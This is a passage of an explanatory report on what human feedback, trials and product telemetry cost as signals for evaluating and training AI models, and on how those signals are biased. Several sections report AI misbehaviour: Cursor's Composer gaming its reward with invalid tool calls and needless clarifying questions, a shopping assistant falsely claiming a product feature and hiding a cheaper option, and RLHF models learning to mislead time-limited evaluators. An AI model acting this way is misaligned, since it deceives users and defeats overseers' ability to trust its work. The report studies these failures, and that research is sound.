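Participants received £2.25 each for up to two cases, so each of the 2,400 responses cost about £1.22, close to the price of a preference label on two short chat answers. Two responses, one from each of two groups, cost about £2.44 and have a combined variance of about 0.49 for the choice of care, so a unit of signal costs about £1.20 in pay.

The expensive part was preparing the cases, before any participant saw them. Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Software compared participants' answers with those lists. The researchers tuned it on 200 answers they had scored by hand, and 96% of the answers it accepted from that set were correct. If each of the seven doctors had spent ten hours on the cases and lists at $200 an hour, the bill would have been $14,000, more than three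 times the participants' total pay. However, a developer could reuse the cases to test later models.

The chatbots identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, significantly worse than the control group. In a sample of 30 conversations, people often left out important symptoms, and some did not follow correct advice. The chatbot groups chose the right level of care no more than 44% of the time, about the same as the control group. With 600 responses per group, the trial had 80% power to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in that rate, so a smaller difference could easily have gone undetected.

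The researchers also tried having GPT-4o play the patients instead of human participants. This would have saved the £1.22, but the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, nearly twice the rate of real people. Their scores on individual cases also showed no relationship to those of real participants. The chatbots tested date from 2024 and current ones may do better, but without human participants the study would have missed the gap between what a model knows and what people manage to do with that knowledge.

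In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 novices through 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. About half could use AI and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or 148 hours. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, their time would cost about $3,000 per person and $450,000 in total, excluding laboratory costs.

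The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of tasks, which gave one yes-or-no result for those 148 hours. Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% and 19%, which would have given 90% power with about 75 people per group. At the much lower observed rates, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

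A later analysis that pooled results from all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models are therefore unlikely to improve success more than 2.6-fold, but the data are compatible with anything from a modest harm to a doubling. A developer planning a similar trial would benefit from running a pilot first, because the accuracy of the sample-size calculation depends on how well the developer can guess the success rate.

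### What a trial can miss

A trial measures only the outcomes its designers choose. Balepur and colleagues randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or the limited chatbot. Sessions took about two hours, and the students received course credit. Those with the agent built the game faster and met more of its requirements. But when the students saw two equivalent snippets and had to say which was in their own program, agent users were right 59% of the time and chatbot users 96%.

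Everyone then had 20 minutes to add new features with only the chatbot to help. Agent users started with better code but understood it less well. Their final scores were about 4 percentage points higher, with an interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. With only 27 students in each group, the trial could detect the large difference in understanding but left the effect on later work very uncertain. How much the weaker understanding matters depends on the target outcome, since someone who will maintain a web page for years probably needs to understand its code, while someone who makes one for fun may never need to.

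The choice of tasks can change the direction of the result. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues in which programmers built a basic web server and finished 56% faster with AI. They note that this task is probably similar to much of the model's training data. In their own 2025 trial, AI slowed programmers down on tasks from mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and they warn that this result may not apply to small, new projects. The gap between the two results is far larger than the sampling error in the 2025 trial, but the trials also differed in their participants and tools, so tasks may not explain all of it.

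Some effects appear only after a trial has ended. Becker and colleagues counted the time that programmers spent on corrections after code review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but they could not measure the effects of bugs that surfaced months later. A longer trial would catch more of these, but the models may change while it is running. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the final weeks of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and participants could switch to them, so the AI group's results do not reflect a single model. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, when much newer models were available.

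A company can act on its own results without waiting for a journal, but an eight-week trial is too slow for choosing between versions if it releases a new one every month. If the task stayed the same, the company could reuse the old results and pay only for people to test the new model. That would halve the cost of each comparison, but participants would no longer be randomly assigned to the two groups. If the later recruits were more skilled, or had become better at using AI, the new model would appear better than it was.

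## What does feedback from deployed products cost, and what does it leave out?

A company with a released product gets new results every day without recruiting anyone. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. The editor logs whether users accept its suggestions. If every request produced a suggestion, users accepted a quarter of them, and the results were independent, three minutes of traffic would be enough to measure the difference in acceptance rate between two versions with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Real tests take longer, mainly because one user's choices tend to resemble each other. They measure only acceptance, which is a proxy for whether the code works.

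### The costs behind a free record

Each additional telemetry record costs almost nothing because the product had to produce the answer anyway. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost of $0.44 per benchmark task for Composer 2.5, a later version of Cursor's coding model, in fast mode. A developer who buys labels or runs a trial has to pay for such outputs, but a product's subscribers help cover their cost.

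Most of the developer's own costs are fixed. The developer needs software in the product that turns users' actions into signals, pipelines that carry the signals to the training system, and a quick way to release the updated model. As a hypothetical example, if ten engineers who cost $400,000 a year each maintain all this and the company runs 100 A/B tests a year, each test costs $40,000, whether it covers a thousand tasks or a million. Telemetry is therefore cheap per signal for a company with millions of users and can be expensive for one with a few hundred.

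Training on the records also incurs computing costs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Training a model that uses 30 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens would therefore take 9 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 625 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $3 an hour, each update would cost under $2,000, but a developer that ran five updates a day would spend about $3.4 million a year.

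Testing also costs the users who receive a worse version. Suppose B gets 2 percentage points fewer tasks right than A, and a week-long test gives B to users for 200,000 tasks. B would fail 4,000 more tasks than A would have. If each failure wastes half an hour of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, users lose $120,000, none of which appears in the developer's accounts. The sample-size formula for trials shows that about 8,800 independent tasks with each version would be enough to detect a gap of that size, and a test that stopped there would cost users about $5,300. But large tests are cheap for the developer, so the developer has little financial reason to stop early.

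It is harder to put a price on the loss of privacy. Conversations and code contain personal and commercial secrets, and a model trained on them may reproduce some of those secrets. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) raises this risk about its own method. Records can also be used outside the product that collected them. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens that include Cursor users' interactions with code and tools. Someone who agreed to let an editor learn from their work may not have expected that use.

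### What buyers pay for user records

The prices that AI companies pay for other firms' logs give an outside estimate of what telemetry is worth. In late 2026, sellers in China were quoting 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430 at 7 yuan to the dollar) for a record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) for a workplace recording that includes every step, according to industry insiders in Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). When the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, the friend suggested selling data instead of making products.

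A behaviour record therefore costs about as much as the $237 preference label on expert documents in the earlier table, but it provides very different data. The label gives one person's choice between two finished answers, while the record shows a sequence of actions that a model can learn to imitate or practise on. The price is a poor guide to how precisely the record would measure the difference between versions A and B.

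Quoted prices may also exceed what the data is worth. Huxiu reports that model companies have begun to calculate the return on their purchases and test whether a dataset improves a model, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was messy. Holding such data is also risky. After four terabytes of data leaked from Mercor, a labelling vendor, the company faced a class action and Meta suspended work with it.

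SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor is a looser indication of what deployment data is worth, because the price also covers the product, its customers and its staff. Semafor expects Cursor's data to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Cursor's training loop

Cursor built its first system of this kind for Tab. The model earns a reward when a user accepts a suggestion and a penalty when the user rejects it. In a simplified version of the scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

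0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model gets the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Training makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely.

The calculation behind each update is unbiased only if the current version of the model produced the data, so Cursor has to release each new version and collect data again. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). They benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, but the higher rate is not evidence that the model wrote more useful code.

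Composer, which edits code and runs commands for the user, goes through a longer cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs automated tests to catch serious regressions before releasing the update.

Each cycle needs so much data because the signal is noisy. If a change in the model's behaviour raises the share of edits that users keep from 70% to 71%, the formula for trials gives a requirement of about 33,000 independent examples each of the old and new behaviour to detect the difference. A model has many behaviours to adjust at once, and users keep or delete edits for many reasons unrelated to quality.

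In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups may have come from speed rather than better code. Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures.

Cursor describes two ways in which Composer learned to game its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, such as the one that reads files. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the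 reward. Otherwise, the editing rate would have fallen sharply.

In both cases, the model learned to turn its likely failures into a kind of outcome that the reward left out. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users object when they don't get what they need. That is plausible for broken commands, which users notice at once, but much less so for behaviour that users enjoy or cannot detect, such as flattery or a bug that appears a month later.

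Cursor expects agents to work in the background for hours before the user returns. This will make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

### Users who say nothing

Cursor can learn from edits because programmers have to act on them, but readers of a chatbot's answer often do nothing that a log would record. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs up or down, and an earlier finding that asking for feedback too often can make users less satisfied.

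A small share would be enough if it were a random sample, but people who respond usually differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 70% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users click thumbs up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users click thumbs down 3% of the time. The developer receives 7,000 positive ratings and 9,000 negative ones, so satisfaction appears to be 44%. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points, but the bias is 26 points. Measured by the effective sample size described earlier, these 16,000 ratings are about as accurate as asking three randomly chosen users.

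Despite this bias, a comparison between versions can be roughly accurate if satisfied and dissatisfied users each keep responding at the same rate. If satisfaction rises from 70% to 75% in the example, the positive share rises from 44% to 50%, which is close to the true change. But if satisfaction stays at 70% and the new version's friendlier tone makes satisfied users twice as likely to click, the positive share rises from 44% to 61%. An A/B test does not prevent this, because the versions can change who responds.

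Treating silence as a negative rating doesn't solve the problem, because a user who closes the window after learning what they wanted to know could leave the same log as one who closes it because the answer was useless.

### Estimating what silent users think

*ImplicitRM* is a method for training a reward model on records of this kind. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use copying an answer as their main example. They assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also disposed to act on it. These two conditions sort answers into four groups. Only the group that meets both produces copies, so the other three look the same in the log.

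The method uses one model to estimate y, the probability that the user likes an answer, and another to estimate t, the probability that the user is disposed to act. If the user did not copy the answer, the probability that they liked it anyway is

y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Suppose users like 70% of answers (y = 0.7). For a factual answer that people want to paste into a document, the chance that a user copies an answer they like might be 90% (t = 0.9). There is then a 19% chance that the user liked an uncopied answer. In casual conversation, where t might be 0.1, that chance is 68%. A failure to copy is therefore strong evidence of dissatisfaction in the first case and almost no evidence in the second.

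During training, the method counts each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked, in proportion to these probabilities. It uses the result to update both models, recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated group probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the log records only how often people copy, which depends on y multiplied by t. A copy rate of 20% could mean that 80% of users like an answer and a quarter are disposed to copy it, or that 40% like it and half are disposed to copy it. A developer cannot distinguish these cases by collecting more records of the same kind without further assumptions about how y and t vary between answers. Asking a random sample of users whether they liked the answer could solve this, provided that most of them reply.

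The method also assumes that a copy means approval. Users sometimes copy by mistake, as the researchers acknowledge, and a programmer might copy faulty code to repair it.

The researchers simulated silence by taking three datasets with explicit ratings and hiding some of the positive ones, according to an assigned probability that the user would act. On UltraFeedback, a reward model that treated every unmarked answer as negative explained 15% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 52% for ImplicitRM and 48% for the best rival method. On HelpSteer, the figures were 12%, 31% and 28%. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer treating silence as rejection, a mistake that several existing methods already avoid to some extent. The tests don't show how well ImplicitRM would work on real logs, where nobody knows what determines whether users respond.

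Another approach is to record more of what users do when they don't rate answers. Chang and colleagues had 59 paid, consenting workers ask chatbots questions while a website tracked their mouse movements and used a webcam to track their gaze. Reward models given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. If the errors are random and the answers are closely matched, about 13 such predictions carry as much information as one stated preference.

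Mouse data was more useful than eye tracking, and many products could collect it at almost no cost. It was useful partly because readers had to scroll through long answers, so it may work less well for short ones. Eye tracking would require users to keep a camera on while they use a chatbot, and many would probably refuse.

### Complaints in conversation

People who continue a conversation often say what was wrong with the last answer. Liu and colleagues studied logs from WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversations, and LMSYS, which came from a site where people compare models. They labelled each message after the first in 109 conversations, and over half of those messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Praise was rare and sometimes came from people encouraging the model to carry out harmful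 requests, so a model that learned from all praise would learn to comply with such requests.

Finding the feedback automatically added more noise. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. A newer model would probably do better, but two human annotators also disagreed on some messages.

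To test whether the complaints could improve a model, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. GPT-4o-mini received only the request in one condition, and also the old answer and the complaint in the other. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. The table shows the results for WildChat data.

| Model and benchmark | Trained on answers written without the complaint | Trained on answers written with the complaint |
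|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench consists of short questions written for testing, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. The results may differ because WildBench requests are already clear and a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. With LMSYS data, the complaints made little difference on MT-Bench and again lowered WildBench scores.

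Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem lies in the evaluation. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and an AI judge may miss an improvement that depends on something only the user knew or noticed. To test this, they planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests. In one example, they changed a database command meant to delete inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. They then had a model revise each faulty answer with or without a simulated user's comment explaining how to fix it.

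Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the errors with the comment and 86% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 78% with the comment and 43% without. Even telling a model only that something was wrong helped a little. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

For the cases where only the revision with feedback had solved the problem, the researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the corrected answer 55% of the time on the planted errors and 34% of the time on real conversations. Chance is not 50% here, because the judge could also declare a tie, but a judge that misses so many corrections could easily hide the value of feedback. For Qwen3-8B's revisions of the planted errors, it chose the corrected answer 81% of the time,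 probably because many errors that the small model could not fix without feedback were easy for a stronger one to spot. The judge seems to have had most trouble with errors that a model closer to its own ability could not fix alone.

The evidence from planted errors is fairly strong, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. Human checks also largely agreed with the automated verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error (kappa of 0.81). For real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, so the increase from 70% to 89% is much less certain. In those conversations, the automated grader checked whether a revision had addressed the user's feedback, which gave an advantage to the model that had read that feedback.

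The study also didn't train any models, so it doesn't show that the models of Liu and colleagues were better than their WildBench scores suggested. A user's comment can help fix one answer but still be poor training data for answering other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Their filter classified only 48% of the feedback in real conversations as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. A developer who trains on the rest without recording whose preference it was will teach the model to apply one user's preferences to everyone.

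### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Code repositories give a more reliable signal than comments in a chat because they record which changes became part of a project. Comparing models this way is still difficult, since programmers choose which model to use. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) found that on seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, projects accepted changes made with Claude Opus 4.8 more often than changes made with the stronger Fable 5, by 2.6 percentage points. When Hua compared only changes by the same person in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant, so most of the apparent advantage came from differences between people and projects.

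In June 2026, a US export control directive created something closer to an experiment. It made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, starting three days after its release, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in those three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of their pull requests, or proposed code changes, that were merged into the project within seven days. GitHub, which hosts the projects, had already recorded this data publicly, so it cost almost nothing to collect.

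The analysis compares the periods when Fable 5 was available with the suspension between them, adjusting for lasting differences between programmers and for changes that affected everyone on the same day. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 was an increase of 1.4 percentage points in the share of accepted changes (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

That interval implies a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the study had 80% power only for effects of about 4 points or more. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take roughly 16 times as much data, or nearly 5,000 affected programmers. Many more people than that probably used Fable 5, but only about 1% of the accepted changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, named the model in their public description. Anthropic's own logs would presumably identify the model every time. Use of Fable 5 was also patchy, with only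 27% of the group's changes naming it after it came back. Adjusting for this gives an estimated effect of 2.7 points on a change that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

The outcome measure, whether a change was accepted, would have been flawed even with more data. Before Fable 5 was released, these programmers already got 93% of their changes accepted, so the rate could rise by at most 7 percentage points. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% of merges into the project were made from the author's own account, and the typical change was merged less than half an hour after it was proposed. Acceptance therefore mostly meant that the author considered the work finished, and few authors could have discovered a subtle bug so soon.

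Suppose a 10-point rise in the share of correct tasks raises acceptance by only 1 point. A developer would then have to multiply Hua's result by ten to estimate the effect on correctness, which gives 14 points with an interval from −14 to +43. The records were almost free, but on this assumption they are compatible with anything from a large drop in correctness to a much larger gain.

Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades, covering 1,208 programmers and 15,442 changes. Acceptance changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Because programmers chose when to upgrade, this comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect, but it is much more precise. The share of changes that failed an automated check, which depends less on the author's opinion, changed by +0.3 points (interval −1.4 to +2.0).

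Hua suggests that programmers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do. That would explain why the newer models' higher benchmark scores did not show up in accepted work. But a better model could also save time or prevent bugs that surface months later, and neither benefit would necessarily change whether an author accepts their own code within a week.

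## How far do people's ratings depart from their results?

To measure how biased a rating is, a developer needs the rating and the result for the same piece of work. Few studies collect both. In some of those that do, a language model replaces the human rater or generates a fictional result, which weakens the evidence.

### Acceptance and time saved

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could from a pool of 17. A control group had no AI. The others each used one of seven models, three that suggested code as they typed and four that answered questions in a chat window. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. Each participant received a $15 gift card, and together they completed 888 tasks, so each completed task cost about $4.10 in pay.

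| Model | Change in time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |

GPT-3.5 did best on every measure, but the order of the two CodeLlama models depended on the measure. Participants accepted a larger share of the smaller model's suggestions and rated it more helpful, even though it saved them no time. Their comments suggest some reasons for the lower ratings of the larger model. Over half of the comments on CodeLlama-34b's suggestions were complaints that the model lacked context, and its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Participants also rated chat as more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with each.

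This is weak evidence of a reversal, because each model had only about 30 users. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could the larger model's time saving over no AI (p = 0.12). The chat versions give a clearer contrast. People using the larger model finished tasks 23% faster than people using the smaller one (interval 3% to 39%), but they copied code from about the same share of messages (27% against 29%).

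Whether programmers kept a model's code was a better guide to results than whether they accepted it. Code they had accepted from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b was more likely to be intact up to a minute later than code from CodeLlama-7b. This gives some support to how Cursor and the Copilot teams track whether edits survive, though a minute is too short for most bugs to appear.

These models are now obsolete, but newer studies also find gaps between ratings and results, or between one group's ratings and another's. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examines 5,000 conversations, rated by real users, in which an assistant offered to guide them through a recipe or a DIY job. Users who completed the task gave an average rating of 4.17 out of 5, and those who never started gave 3.05. Ratings therefore follow results to some extent, although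 people who liked the assistant may have been more willing to carry on.

Three annotators then read the transcripts and tried to rate them as the user would have. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' own. A developer who checked only agreement between annotators would have thought these labels were good. If the relationship is linear and the errors are random, it takes about 17 annotator ratings to match the information in one user's rating (1 / 0.24²).

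### Rating advice before its consequences are known

Advice is usually valuable because of what happens when someone follows it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a person who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict those consequences, and that the prediction depends partly on what the assistant just said. An assistant can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the rater too optimistic, and training on such ratings rewards both.

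They tested this with a shopping assistant. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. The assistant can see that option A costs $1,860 and has 8K, option B costs $1,010 and doesn't state its resolution, and option C costs $1,438 and has 8K. The customer has to ask. The researchers scored the outcome as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
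- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

Option C therefore scores 1, option A scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77, and option B scores −1. An assistant trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B.

Each assistant's training data came from 10,000 comparisons between two conversations. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The assistant built on Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71, which means customers would have been better off buying nothing.

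The researchers' remedy, *hindsight simulation*, shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for the rating. A customer who has bought option B, for instance, learns whether it has 8K resolution. With this change, the same model ended with lower satisfaction, 0.41, but a positive utility of 0.18. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave results in the same direction.

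The simulation does not have to be very accurate. It leaves out the conversation, so the assistant cannot improve the simulated outcome by describing a product more favourably. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small assistant model itself simulated the outcomes instead of the large model.

A rater who sees only some of the consequences can still reward bad advice. In one case, an assistant trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher with the required racks and didn't mention that a $770 one also had them. The rater learned only about the product the customer had bought, so they didn't penalize the assistant for concealing the cheaper one.

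Liang and colleagues also calculate how much the unseen future can matter. Suppose each further step counts for a fraction γ of the one before it, and the rewards at any step differ by at most r. If the rater sees N steps after the conversation, the later ones can change the comparison by at most

r × γ^(N + 1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and r = 1, this limit is 9 for a rater who sees none of the later steps and 0.05 for one who sees 50. The limit holds if the rater judges the visible steps correctly.

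Almost everything in the training experiments was simulated. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger Meta model, played the customers, rated the conversations and produced the outcomes. As a check, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in 18.

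The main human study had 200 people, 100 for each of two assistants built on Llama-3-8B. Participants chose among fictional products, rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Those who had bought something could then keep or return it.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
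| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, with a difference of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.14, so collecting more of them would not have revealed the large difference in utility. Measuring utility cost about $2.50 per unit of signal, because each participant earned $1.10 and a pair of participants, one for each assistant, had a combined variance of 1.12. The cost was this low because the products were fictional and the researchers already knew which ones met the requirement. To measure utility, a real shop would have to wait for delivery and perhaps for weeks of use. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

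Two studies from 2026 also suggest that people expect too much from AI before they use it on a task. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares predicted with actual time and effort on simple tasks and finds that people overestimate how much of each AI saves them. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants expected to do better at a pointing task when they believed that AI was helping. They received no real help, and their ratings after the task were no higher than without the AI label.

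But the programmers in METR's study still thought AI had saved them time after finishing tasks on which it had slowed them down. This may be because they could not see how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, whereas a shopper can check whether a television has 8K resolution. Waiting until the work is done removes the bias only if the rater can then observe the result that matters.

### Evaluators with limited time

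In a shop, the result comes after the rating, but an error in an answer or a program is already there when the rater sees it. The rater may just not have time to find it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on a signal that imitates such raters. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the reward-model method that OpenAI used in 2022.

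The researchers knew which answers were correct. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

After training, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14 percentage points, but the share that worked barely changed. Approval had therefore become about 14 points more biased as a measure of correctness. A developer who compared approval rates on 250 programs from each version would have seen a gap of about three standard errors and concluded that the model had improved.

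The evaluators became worse at catching faults. On programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 30% of the earlier programs and 48% of the later ones. For questions about texts, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% with one training set-up and from 47% to 70% with the other. Evaluators put in about as much effort as before, or slightly more. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

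Other researchers have since challenged the training set-up. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) reports that the code cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not see the texts, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In new experiments, Chandna and Fluri gave both models the full text and used a newer base model. In the one set-up they repeated, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

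The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes the first author's side of the dispute. The original team replies that many companies also have to truncate long inputs, and that withholding the text simulates the situation of people who have no time to read it. This fairly describes some rating work, but a developer who wanted accurate answers would try hard to avoid training on unanswerable questions.

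The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, and their objections to the programming experiment are milder because the code truncated only about a third of the problems. They therefore have not overturned the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models. But the study is much weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce such models, or that the effect would be this large.

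### Bias that grows during training

A fixed bias is fairly easy to correct. In the coding example, raters' liking for B's long explanations added 8 points to its apparent lead in task success. If B's style always had that effect, the developer could measure it in one outcome trial and subtract it from later comparisons. But if the developer trains the next version on the same ratings, that version may write even longer explanations. If those add 16 points, subtracting the old 8 leaves an error of 8 points, which the developer can't detect from the ratings alone.

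In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this kind of error grows. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to choose between pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these choices, optimised an assistant against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

One way to optimise is *best-of-n*: generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. The researchers measured how far this moves the assistant's answers from where they started using a quantity called *KL divergence*, which for best-of-n is

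KL = ln(n) − (n − 1) / n

If d is the square root of KL, the gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain rises at first, peaks at d = α / 2β and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the formula is the same except that log d replaces the last d.

The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and assumes that the reward model's score rises in proportion to d. In the experiments, that score also kept rising after the gold score began to fall.

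| Answers per request | Gain according to the reward model | True gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.00 |

Two effects contribute to the bias. The first comes from random error alone. Random errors cancel out in an average, but a system that picks the highest score tends to pick answers with positive errors. If errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of 16 answers will on average appear to be 2.5 standard deviations of true quality above the mean but will really be 1.25 above it. Under these assumptions, random error shrinks the average gain but cannot turn it into a loss.

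Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to the second effect, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are far too long.

The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train an assistant directly on preference pairs. The study used GPT-4's judgments as the true score, so its outcomes were also simulated. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one known bias can leave others for the model to exploit.

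More labels do help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Increasing K beyond about log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 40%. At the earlier price of $1.24 per label for short answers, the cost rises from about $740 to $372,000.

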